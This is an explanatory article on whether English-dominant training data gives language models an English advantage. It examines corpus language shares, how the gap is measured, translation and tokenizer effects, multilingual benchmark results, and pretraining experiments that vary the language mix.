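# Does English-dominant training data make language models better in English?

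## What English-dominant data, zero-shot testing and an English advantage mean

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge collection of text how to continue a piece of writing. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and solve problems in many languages, but most of the text the models learn from is English. As one would expect, the models usually work best in English, but a few careful tests have had different results. Models did better in Polish than in English on a test with long documents, and several of the strongest recent models do almost as well on translated versions of an exam as on the English original. The amount of English in the training text may matter less than people assume, or some of these tests may measure something besides skill in a language. Both are probably true to some degree, and working out how much requires a few terms.

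A model's training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right piece more likely. The model gets most of its grammar and factual knowledge from repeating this over trillions of words. Post-training comes afterwards and uses far less text. Developers show the model requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning), and they have it attempt tasks and reward the better attempts (reinforcement learning). "English-dominant" nearly always describes the pretraining corpus, which is the text used in the first stage. Post-training has its own language mix, which could widen or narrow a gap left by pretraining.

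### How much of the corpus is English

Roughly 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was English, according to *Checking in on multilingual large language models*, a post on the blog multiplex. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, is one of the few models whose developers published a breakdown by language. Its training data was 89.7% English, and no other listed language exceeded 0.2%. Both models are now outdated, and the technical reports for newer ones mostly omit the breakdown.

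Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the missing figures from the models' output. They assumed that a model given no prompt produces languages in about the proportions of its training text. They gave each model only the marker that opens a text and let it generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each token according to the model's unadjusted probabilities. A language-identification program, fastText, then labelled every sequence, and they took the fraction labelled English as the estimate of English's share of the training text. For comparison, they also ran fastText on 100,000 documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

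| Corpus or model | English, % | Largest other language listed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample of the web) | 43.0 | Russian, 9.8 |
| Llama 2 (Meta's published figure) | 89.7 | Russian, German and French, 0.2 each |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | Chinese, 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7 | Chinese, 16.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | Chinese, 22.8 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | Spanish, 6.2 |
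| Sarashina2.2 (Japanese developer) | 73.7 | Japanese, 21.3 |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japanese developer) | 63.4 | Japanese, 36.4 |

English makes up a larger share of the training data for each of these models, including those from China and Japan, than it does of the web. Russian, the second most common language on the web, makes up 0.6% of Qwen 3's training data.

The estimates deserve some caution. Takase and Honda checked their method by comparing their estimate for Llama 2 with Meta's published breakdown, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of language pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They got 0.77 and 0.80 for the two sizes of Llama 2 they tried; ignoring ties, 0.80 means that about nine pairs in ten agree. For three models with public corpora, the correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. This is decent evidence that the method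 gets the order of languages roughly right. But a rank correlation doesn't measure how accurate the percentages are, so a method that put English at 75% when the truth was 90% could still score a perfect 1. The estimates also come from small versions of each model (three to eight billion parameters for Llama 3.1, Qwen and Gemma), so applying them to the larger versions assumes that the developers used the same mix. It seems safe to conclude that English dominates all of these corpora and that Llama 3.1's is more English than Gemma 3's. The 1.5-point difference between Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 is too small to support a conclusion.

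Takase and Honda also tried the method on versions of Llama 2 trained further after pretraining, but the correlation fell to 0.62 and 0.60, so they kept to pretraining-only models. The drop is weak evidence that later training changes which languages a model produces. If so, a language's share of the pretraining data doesn't fully describe the finished model.

A language's share of the training data is also different from its amount. Japanese makes up an estimated 0.8% of Qwen 2.5's corpus, but the corpus is so large that this comes to about 144 billion tokens. Of the two Japanese developers' models, LLM-jp has the higher Japanese share, yet its 13-billion-parameter version was trained on an estimated 911 billion Japanese tokens, against 2,339 billion for Sarashina2.2. If a model needs enough Japanese rather than a high proportion of it, the percentages in the table will be misleading. Researchers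 who call a language "high-resource" or "low-resource" are referring to the amount of digital text that exists for a developer to collect.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In zero-shot prompting, the model gets instructions and a question but no worked examples. *Better to Ask in English* (Dey, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024) used a typical prompt, which gives the model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model has to reply with the label alone. For example, if the premise is "a man is playing a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "a man is performing", the label is "entailment". A few-shot prompt would put some solved pairs before the question.

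Even a prompt this short involves several choices about language. Dey and colleagues had native speakers write the instruction in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and made further versions with Google's translation service, but kept the three labels in English. They recorded a reply with no recognisable label as "None" and counted it as wrong. To get an Urdu item right, a model therefore has to understand two Urdu sentences, follow an Urdu instruction and produce an English word in the right format. A low score could reflect trouble at any of these steps.

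The other, older meaning of "zero-shot" concerns training. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, researchers train a model on a task in one or more languages and test it in a language that the task's training data leaves out. For example, XNLI, the dataset behind Dey and colleagues' prompt, has 392,702 training pairs, and someone could train a model on the English ones and then test it in Urdu. This would be zero-shot because the model was given no Urdu training examples for the task. It may still have been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of the task in English, and its pretraining data may have included plenty of Urdu.

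The difference matters when explaining an English advantage. If a model practised a task only in English and then does better in English, the task training is an obvious possible cause, and the pretraining corpus may have little to do with it. Zero-shot prompting rules out that explanation in principle, but may not fully do so in practice. Instruction tuning often includes tasks much like the ones in the tests, and a prompt without examples doesn't show what the model practised earlier or in which language. For present-day chat models, "zero-shot" on its own nearly always means prompting.

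### Putting a number on the advantage

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in English and 60 of the same questions correctly in Swahili. Its English gap is the difference:

80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

Its relative score in Swahili is the ratio:

60 ÷ 80 = 75%.

A negative gap, or a relative score above 100%, means that the other language came out ahead.

Two models can have the same gap between English and Swahili but different relative scores. A model that scores 80 in English and 60 in Swahili has a gap of 20 points and a relative score of 75%. A weaker model that scores 50 and 30 has the same gap, but its relative score is 60%. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, even 60% overstates how well the weaker model does in Swahili, because blind guessing scores 25. After subtracting 25 from every score, the first model keeps 35 of its 55 points in Swahili,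 or 64%, while the second keeps 5 of its 25, or 20%. The second model does barely better than guessing in Swahili, which isn't obvious from the gap or the unadjusted relative score.

Easy tests cause the opposite problem. If a model scores 97% in English and 95% in Swahili, the small gap may mean that the language makes little difference, or only that the questions were too easy to reveal a larger one. Chance also affects scores. On a test of 250 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will usually score between about 75% and 85%, so a lead of two or three points for any language on one such test is weak evidence of a real difference.

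### Parallel tests and native tests

Measuring the English gap requires a parallel test, which asks the same questions in both languages. Most parallel tests are first written in English. For XNLI, human translators translated the English test questions into fourteen other languages, but the training pairs were machine-translated. Other researchers later used machine translation to make a Bangla version, including its test questions. So when Dey and colleagues compared Bangla with Hindi and Urdu, they were also comparing machine translation with human translation. MGSM, another parallel test, is a set of school maths problems originally written in English.

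Translation can make a question harder. In an account published by Stanford (2025), a researcher who worked on Vietnamese says many earlier systems relied on automatic translation and often failed. Each word made sense, but the phrasing was highly unnatural and culturally wrong. If a model fails on a sentence no Vietnamese speaker would write, that doesn't show it is bad at Vietnamese. Translation can also remove a clue the question depends on. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", so an English puzzle that relies on "she" may have no answer in Turkish.

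Translation can also make a question easier. An example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", followed by the question of what is too big. In English, the reader has to use what they know about trophies and suitcases. In French, "trophée" is masculine and "valise" is feminine, so the pronoun "il" shows that the trophy is too big. A translator may also replace a rare word with a common one or clear up an ambiguity in the original. These effects don't depend on how much French or Turkish is in the model's training data.

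Even a perfect translation leaves a test's subject matter unchanged. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, includes questions on US history and US law. In Hindi, those questions are still about the United States, and most of the writing that would help answer them is in English. Takase and Honda give this as a reason to doubt that such tests are independent of language, even when the skill they are meant to measure, such as reasoning, seems to be.

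A native test avoids these problems because its questions are written in the language being tested. Takase and Honda used several Japanese ones, including the question sets NIILC and JAQKET, to examine knowledge of Japanese culture. The blog multiplex argues that Global PIQA, a test of everyday common sense in more than 100 languages, is a more rigorous measure than a translated English exam. But a native test gives up the matched comparison. If a model scores 70 on a Japanese quiz and 80 on an English one, the English quiz may simply have been easier, and there may be no English gap in the strict sense. It helps to see both kinds of test, since parallel tests keep the questions the same but favour the place the questions came from.

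### What a tokenizer does

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) describes the usual method for building that list. It starts with single letters, finds the two pieces that most often appear side by side in a large body of text, joins them, and adds the result to the list. It repeats this until the list is full, which for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 means about 200,000 entries. If the text is mostly English, "t" and "h" join early, then "th" and "e", and common English words soon get their own entries. Words from rarer languages stay split into pieces. "Meeting" is one token for GPT-6.1, while its Swedish equivalent, "mötet", takes two: "mö" and "tet".

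A teaching page from the University of New Mexico compares how the same sentence is tokenized in English and French. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please" into 13 tokens, about one for each word and punctuation mark. It splits the French version, "Je voudrais acheter un billet de train pour Tokyo, s'il vous plaît", into 19. "Voudrais" becomes "v", "oud" and "rais", "billet" becomes "bil" and "let", and "plaît" becomes "pla" and "ît". GPT-5's tokenizer splits the same French sentence into 15 tokens, so developers can improve how French is tokenized.

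French and Swedish need relatively few extra tokens. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026) describes a study of 200 languages by CLEAR, a research coalition concerned with fairness between languages in AI. One model needed up to 17 times as many tokens for some languages as for others. Users pay by the token, so they pay more to use the languages that need more tokens. The model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so a document in one of those languages reaches the limit sooner. A higher token count does not show whether splitting text into more tokens also makes answers less accurate.

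English-heavy data explains only part of these differences. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each trained on a single language. Token counts for equivalent text still varied widely when the amount of data, its content and the vocabulary size were the same, so some of the difference comes from the languages and their writing systems. Similarity to other languages also matters. CLEAR found that Asturian, which has few speakers and does not appear in Common Crawl's language data, benefits from using the Latin alphabet and from resembling better-covered languages such as Italian.

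### The expectation to be tested

Dey and colleagues give the common explanation for an English advantage, which is that models are biased towards English because they learn mostly from English data. They cite Llama 2's corpus, which is roughly 90% English. If this explanation is right, a larger share of English in pretraining should produce a larger English advantage, other things being equal.

One way to check whether English-dominant data causes an English advantage is to compare models. Llama 3.1's training data is an estimated 92% English and Gemma 3's is 75%, so Llama should show wider gaps between English and other languages. Another way is to compare languages within a model. Chinese makes up an estimated 22.8% of Qwen 3's corpus and Japanese 0.4%, so the model's Chinese results should be much closer to its English results than its Japanese results are. But Llama and Gemma also differ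 in size, total training text and post-training, and Chinese and Japanese versions of a test differ in translation quality and in how the tokenizer splits them. A wide gap in either comparison would fit the expectation without showing that the English share caused it. A more direct check is to train several models that differ only in language mix and see whether the gap grows with the share of English.

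## One exam in 29 languages and the gap it shows

The strongest direct evidence of an English advantage comes from *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an exam with the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages, covering 14 disciplines. The team translated it from English into the 28 other languages, starting from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam that usually offers ten possible answers instead of four. They kept 70 questions for worked examples and scored models on the other 11,759, enough that chance moves a score by less than a point either way.

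### Translating and checking the questions

Four specialists first spent about 20 hours cleaning up the English text, because a mistake there would carry over into every translation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 then translated each question and revised its translation after comparing it with the English. Two OpenAI models checked the translations (o3 for Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, GPT-4.1 for the rest) and flagged serious discrepancies for people to resolve.

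In each of 15 languages, two professional translators rated the translations of a sample of 280 questions from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. If both gave a discipline less than 3 on any measure, the team retranslated all of it, which happened only with law in Yoruba. Average accuracy ranged from 4.06 in Yoruba and 4.14 in Wolof, a language of Senegal, to 4.90 in Korean. The team also had human translators translate the same sample into Japanese. Their translations scored 4.24 for accuracy and the model's scored 4.60, so machine translation isn't an obvious weakness here.

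Still, 280 questions is about 2% of the exam, and 13 languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Russian, had no expert ratings. The least accurate translations were also in the languages where models do worst, so some of the gap for Wolof and Yoruba may come from the translation. Most of it probably doesn't, because a rating above 4 means only minor errors and the gaps are very large.

### Zero-shot scores

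Xuan and colleagues tested all 36 models with five worked examples, but tested only five models on the full exam without examples (zero-shot). Two of those five, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, also have a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so there are seven sets of zero-shot scores. The last column below is the English score minus the average score for the other 28 languages.

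| Model, zero-shot | English | Spanish | Chinese | Swahili | Wolof | Average English gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 76.1 | 73.8 | 77.1 | 71.1 | 45.0 | 5.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B (French developer) | 67.5 | 64.1 | 61.1 | 39.2 | 4.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.3 | 68.2 | 66.0 | 41.9 | 19.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 66.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 21.3 | 0.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 75.5 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 0.7 | 10.9 |
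| Qwen3 32B | 64.2 | 69.5 | 66.0 | 27.4 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 71.1 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 57.2 | 0.8 | 9.6 |

English is ahead of the average in every row, often by a lot. The largest gap between English and any other language is 75 points, from Qwen3 30B in thinking mode, which got 75.5% in English and 0.5% in Yoruba.

That 0.5% is far below the roughly 10% a model would get by picking answers at random. To score near zero, a model has to fail to give an answer that the scoring program can read, perhaps because it never finishes or doesn't follow the requested format. This is still a failure for a Yoruba speaker, but the score doesn't measure how much the model knows or understands in Yoruba.

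The same problem seems to affect some large languages. GPT-4.1 scored 76.1 in Ukrainian but only 50.0 in Russian, and Qwen3 32B scored 24.8 in Russian. Neither model is likely to be that much worse at Russian than at Ukrainian or Serbian, and both scored about 70 in Russian when given five examples to follow. Anyone who quotes a zero-shot gap from this exam should check that it isn't mostly a formatting problem.

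### Worked examples and model size

Worked examples generally helped most in the languages a model knows least, with some exceptions. The average English gap narrowed for five of the seven sets of scores, most of all for Qwen3 30B without thinking (from 18.1 points to 14.3). For Qwen3 32B, examples raised Wolof from 2.1 to 26.1 and English from 64.2 to 71.8. But GPT-4.1's gap widened from 5.1 to 7.3, because examples raised its English score by 3.7 points and lowered its scores in Chinese by 1.6 and Wolof by 1.8. GPT-4.1 had done slightly better in Portuguese and Chinese than in English without examples, but English came first once they were added.

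Larger models usually have smaller gaps. Qwen3 comes in several sizes, which Xuan and colleagues compared with five worked examples:

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | English | French | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 59.2 | 54.5 | 39.3 | 16.2 |
| 8 billion | 63.3 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 6.9 |
| 14 billion | 68.6 | 65.2 | 53.7 | 29.0 |
| 32 billion | 71.8 | 68.4 | 61.5 | 46.4 |

The gap between English and Hindi shrank from about 20 points in the smallest model to about 10 in the largest. The gap with French was already small and barely changed. Performance in Swahili fell before it rose, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored below chance. If Alibaba trained all four sizes on the same mix of languages, then a model's size affects its English gap even when the share of English in the training data stays the same.

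The gap can also make a small model look fairer than it is. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, gave a 588-question version of the exam, zero-shot, to Google's Gemma 3 models. The average English gap was 2.7 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 6.4 for the 27-billion one. The smaller model's gap was narrower only because it did so badly in English that it had little room to do worse in other languages.

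To correct for this, they asked each question ten times in each language. For question *i*, call the fraction of correct answers in English *sᵢ* and the average fraction in the other languages *tᵢ*. They then found the slope *m* that makes the line *t* = *m* × *s* fit best, by minimising

Σ (*tᵢ* − *m* × *sᵢ*)².

A slope of 1 means the model does as well in other languages as in English on questions of every difficulty. The slope rose from 0.58 for the smallest Gemma to 0.77 for the largest. If the largest model always gets a question right in English, it gets it right roughly 77% of the time in other languages. By this measure the larger model is clearly better, whereas the gap suggests it is worse.

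### School maths in eleven languages

MGSM is older and much smaller. In *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) paid professional translators to translate 250 English grade-school math word problems into ten languages. The translators had to sign a promise not to use machine translation. Most of the tests gave the model six worked examples, so those results are not zero-shot.

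Google's PaLM, whose training text was 78% English, solved 62.4% of the problems in English when it wrote its reasoning in the language of the question. It averaged 47.9% in six high-resource languages and 44.9% in four low-resource ones. PaLM's training text contained about 550 times as much French as Bengali (3.3% against 0.006%), yet it scored 46.4% in French and 46.0% in Bengali. GPT-3's scores varied much more, from 53.6% in English to 37.6% in French and 6.4% in Bengali. Part of this variation may be due to its tokenizer, because in some languages six examples didn't fit in GPT-3's input and Shi and colleagues had to use fewer.

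Takase and Honda ran the same test in 2026 on four models with downloadable weights, again with six worked examples.

| Model, six examples | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.2 | 86.4 | 64.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 88.8 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 54.8 |
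| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 92.4 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 88.8 | 84.4 |

All four models scored highest in English, and on average they scored 11 to 18 points lower in the other ten languages. Takase and Honda take this as a sign of English-heavy training. But Gemma scored higher in Swahili and Thai than in French and Japanese, which would be odd if the amount of training text were the main cause.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, had noticed the same oddity with French and found that much of the problem was in the test. Despite the professional translators, one German question has "each additional glass" where the English has "every second glass", which changes the answer. Another asks how many girls are in the scouts instead of how many are not. Scoring was also a problem. French speakers may write two thousand as "2.000", and a common scoring program read the full stop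 as a decimal point. The program also couldn't read Bengali numerals, which Gemma often used.

Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the scoring and tested the models again. GPT-5's French score rose from 80.0 to 98.4. Gemma 3 27B's average English gap fell from 14 points to 5, and for the strongest models the gap nearly vanished. The correction may go slightly too far, because when most strong models failed a translated question, they had Gemini retranslate it and kept revising until models could solve it. This fixes bad translations but could also make a few questions easier than the English originals. Even so, a good part of the gap that Takase and Honda measured probably comes from errors in the test. The two studies used different scoring software, so we can't say exactly how much.

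### English against Bangla, Hindi and Urdu

Dey and colleagues measured a zero-shot gap in 2024 with the entailment task described earlier, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They reported macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and falls when a model misses a label or uses it wrongly. With instructions written by native speakers, Gemini Pro scored 73.4 in English, 61.7 in both Bangla and Hindi, and 46.1 in Urdu. English led by 11.6 to 27.3 points with Gemini Pro, 15 to 22 with GPT-4, and 20 to 23 with Llama 2.

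The 27-point gap for Urdu depends on how the instruction is worded. When Dey and colleagues replaced the native speaker's Urdu instruction with a machine translation of the Bangla one, Gemini's Urdu score rose to 58.4, while its English score with a translated instruction stayed at about 73. This cut the gap by nearly half. With the original instruction, Gemini had rarely recognised entailment in Urdu.

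They also gave the models 204 sentences to sort by topic, such as health, sports or travel. GPT-4 was right 86.3% of the time in both English and Bangla, 84.8% in Hindi and 86.8% in Urdu. Gemini Pro's scores ranged from 81.4% to 84.8%. Only Llama 2 did much better in English, scoring 59% compared with 20% to 25% in the other languages.

Dey and colleagues suggest that scores on the topic test may be more even across languages because the dataset is smaller and perhaps of better quality. A smaller dataset makes the scores noisier (one sentence is worth half a point), but it doesn't make the questions easier. A more likely reason is that a few familiar words can reveal a sentence's topic, while entailment can depend on a single "not" or "some". If so, a model can handle a language well enough for one task but not the other, and the size of its English gap depends on the task.

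### English first, or low-resource languages last

A model can do better in English than in any other language without doing better in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, and vice versa, though people often treat the two findings as one. In maths, PaLM scored 14.5 points higher in English than its average for high-resource languages, but that average was only 3 points above the one for low-resource languages.

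In zero-shot tests on MMLU-ProX, GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher in five languages than in English, but 31 points lower in Wolof. Most of English's average lead comes from low scores in a few African languages. Leaving out Wolof, Yoruba, Zulu and the suspicious Russian score reduces that lead from 5.1 points to 2.1.

English came first in only two of the seven sets of zero-shot scores, those of Mistral and Qwen2.5. With five worked examples, it came first in 32 of 42 sets (36 models, six of them tested in two modes). Low-resource languages did badly far more consistently, with either Wolof or Yoruba scoring lowest in all seven zero-shot sets.

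Results on medical questions are similar. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) lists scores for 12 languages on what appears to be a set of 187 questions from MMLU-Pro. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82.4% in English, 82.9% in Spanish and 33.7% in Wolof. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower in English than in eight other languages, including Swahili, but with so few questions the differences could be due to chance. Smaller OpenAI models, such as GPT-5 nano, did best in English by a wide margin. In *HealMed* (2026), mean accuracy was lower in all eight translated languages than in English, and Qwen3 32B in thinking mode scored 21.7 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six higher-resource languages.

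The two patterns probably have different causes. These exams were first written in English, so translation mistakes can lower scores in every other language, which could put English first even if a model were equally good at all of them. Translation mistakes don't explain as easily why scores in Wolof are so far below those in French, since both versions are translations.

### What a correlation with training data can't show

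The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, a blog post from August 2026, compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web pages in it, and concludes that models often lack accuracy where people could use them most. That may well be true, but the post infers the quality of models from the amount of text and has no test scores.

The available scores only partly support the idea that models do better in languages that make up more of their training data. Llama 3.1's corpus is more English than Gemma 3's, so Llama should have the wider gap. It does on MMLU-ProX with five examples, where the gap is 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 13 for the 4-billion Gemma and 12 for the 12-billion Gemma. The results within a single model are less clear. Zero-shot, Qwen3 32B scored 66.0 in Chinese and 58.8 in Japanese, as expected from a corpus with far more Chinese.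 In thinking mode, it scored higher in Japanese (68.5) than in Chinese (67.3).

Languages with little text also differ in other ways that affect scores. Xuan and colleagues rank Nepali last of the 29 languages by available resources, below Wolof. Yet GPT-4.1 scored 74.2 in Nepali, almost the same as in Hindi, a related language with the same script. A model can probably apply much of what it learns from Hindi to Nepali, but the exam includes no such large relative of Wolof. Tokenizers and post-training data also tend to favour the languages with the most text, so a correlation can't separate their effects from that of pretraining.

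Even with a perfect correlation, developers wouldn't know what to change. Suppose a corpus has ten trillion words of English and one billion of Wolof. Deleting half the English would nearly double Wolof's share, but the model would still have only a billion words to learn Wolof from, and it would lose a lot of general knowledge. Adding ten billion words of Wolof would hardly change the English share and might help a great deal. Researchers can't tell whether the problem is too much English or too little Wolof by comparing languages within one finished model. They have to train models on different mixes of languages.

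## Pretraining experiments that vary the share of English

A larger share of English could widen the English gap by making a model better at English or by making it worse at other languages. Only the second harms a Swahili speaker, but the gap looks the same in both cases. Researchers can tell the two apart by training several models from scratch on different mixes of languages. This is expensive, so nearly all of the models are small, and most of the results concern loss instead of exam scores. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on, so lower is better. For each token, it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over many tokens.

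### Adding English with and without removing other text

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on English and 29 other languages, ranging from Chinese and Spanish to Basque and Burmese. They varied English from 0% to 100% of the text. In one set of runs they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so each extra token of English pushed out a token of something else. In the other set they fixed the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, up to a total of 225 billion. The same share of English therefore meant different amounts of text:

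| English share | Fixed total: English / other (billion tokens) | Fixed non-English text: English / other (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 / 90 | 10 / 90 |
| 40% | 40 / 60 | 60 / 90 |
| 60% | 60 / 40 | 135 / 90 |

When the total amount of training data was fixed, the average loss in the other languages hardly changed until English made up about 40% of the data, and then it rose. When the amount of non-English text was fixed instead, that loss stayed roughly level even at 60% English. Results for the 3-billion-parameter models were similar.

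A corpus that was 60% English hurt performance in the other languages in one set of runs but not in the other, so the share of English can't have caused the harm by itself. The obvious difference is that the first set of models trained on 40 billion tokens of other languages and the second on 90 billion. More English data kept improving the models' English, so the gap between English and the other languages could widen even if performance in the others didn't fall.

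However, the second set of runs used more compute. A developer limited to a fixed number of training tokens is in the situation of the first set, where English does compete with French. Foroutan and colleagues also report a weighted average over many languages, so performance in a small language could drop without changing the average much.

On ten multilingual benchmarks, the models' English scores rose with the share of English in the training data. Scores in the other languages didn't fall in either set of runs, even where the loss had got worse. This lack of decline is weaker evidence than the loss, because models this small do poorly on benchmarks and the tests may be too coarse to detect the harm.

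Training a model on many other languages seems to harm its English only a little. Foroutan and colleagues kept English at 40% of a 100-billion-token corpus and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When small languages were given extra weight, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. The researchers suspect that the text in the smallest languages is noisy and that repeating it does some harm.

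### One per cent of fifteen trillion tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and 1% of them are French. The amount of French is:

0.01 × 15,000 billion = 150 billion tokens.

That is more than Foroutan and colleagues used for all 29 of their non-English languages combined. This model's corpus might be 90% English, but it would still contain more French than a corpus of 100 billion tokens entirely in French.

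A small share of French can be enough because the model learns less from each extra token than from the one before. The first few billion tokens cover the grammar and common words, and later ones mostly add rare words and facts. The model can also use what it learned about chemistry from English text when it works in French, to the extent that it shares internal representations between the two languages.

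This works for French because there is plenty of French text to collect. According to *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), MADLAD-400, a large public web corpus, has 2.8 trillion tokens of distinct English text, 363 billion of French, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. A developer with only this source would have to repeat every Swahili text about 195 times to make Swahili 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

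Repetition soon stops helping. Longpre and colleagues estimate the value of repeated text with this formula, where *U* is the amount of distinct text, *D* is the amount the model reads including repeats, and λ sets how fast repeats lose their value:

effective text = *U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) / λ], when *D* is larger than *U*.

As *D* grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the effective text approaches *U* × (1 + 1/λ), so repeating the same Swahili text can't raise it above that limit.

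English therefore displaces another language only if total training is limited and the developer has unused text in that language to replace the English. Both conditions usually hold for French, but a developer who cut the English would have no new Swahili text to add.

### Scaling laws across languages

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Longpre and colleagues fitted theirs to 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They varied model size, training length and language mix, and measured loss in up to 48 languages. For a given target language, the law is:

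loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*_eff^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, *N* is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the runs. *D*_eff is the effective amount of text:

*D*_eff = text in the target language + Σ τᵢ × text in language *i* + τ_other × all remaining text,

with each amount discounted for repetition. The weight τᵢ represents how much a token of language *i* is worth to the target language.

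This law represents English as an amount of text multiplied by a weight, not as a share of the training data. The researchers tested it by predicting the loss for language mixes they had left out of the fitting. The full law had an R² of 0.82 on these mixes, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A version that counted only text in the target language got 0.64, so text in other languages clearly matters. An earlier law, which uses the share of the target language's whole family, got about 0.7.

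To find out which languages help each other, Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on two languages in equal parts. They compared each one with a model trained on the target language alone for *d* = 42 billion tokens, and counted how many tokens, *d*_bi, the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is:

(2*d* − *d*_bi) / *d*.

A score of 0 means the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them in the target language. The monolingual model also used 42 billion, so the partner language neither helped nor hurt. At a score of −0.2, the bilingual model would need 92.4 billion tokens, 46.2 billion of them in the target language, which is 10% more than the monolingual model used.

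English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. This ranking only compares partners with each other. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so at this size and with an even split, a partner usually slowed learning somewhat. English interfered with Chinese, for example. The researchers measured fewer than a hundred scores directly and estimated the rest from other training runs.

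Longpre and colleagues also used runs with more languages to estimate how much a model and its training text must grow to cover them. To serve four times as many languages without a worse loss in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then gets about 32% less text than before (2.74 ÷ 4 = 0.685). Training on the other languages makes up for part of the missing text, but the model needs more capacity to hold them all. They gave every language an equal share in these runs, so the figures don't apply directly to a corpus that is 90% English.

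### When a language has very little text

Adding English to the training data can substantially help a model learn a language with limited text. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, simulated this shortage by using only 200 million distinct tokens of Arabic. They varied the proportion of English, the model size and two training settings over about 1,000 runs. The smallest model, with 150 million parameters, did best when trained on Arabic alone. Larger models did better with English mixed in, and the share of Arabic in the best mix fell as model size increased.

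| Parameters | Best Arabic share | Arabic in the full run, with repeats | Reduction in Arabic loss from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 33% | 4 billion tokens | 5.7% |
| 600 million | 14% | 4 billion tokens | 8.7% |
| 1.43 billion | 10% | 10 billion tokens | 12.9% |

The third column is calculated from the share and the length of each run. The best share of Arabic fell by more than two-thirds, but the planned amount of Arabic more than doubled because the larger models trained for much longer.

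Jeha and colleagues think English helps partly by keeping the model from memorising Arabic texts it sees repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) supports this, as it found that models tolerate much more repetition of scarce text when it is mixed with other text. English also supplies knowledge that isn't in the Arabic texts. On ARC Easy, simple science questions that Jeha's team machine-translated into Arabic, the largest Arabic-only model scored 31.1%, where guessing gives 25%. A model trained with the same settings on both Arabic and English scored 6.3 points higher, at about 37%.

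The model trained on both Arabic and English scored 47% on the English questions, while the Arabic-only model scored 28%. Adding English also improved the model's Arabic, but by less, so a small lead for Arabic became a lead of about 10 points for English. A developer who wanted only to minimise the gap would have picked the Arabic-only model, even though it scored lower in both languages.

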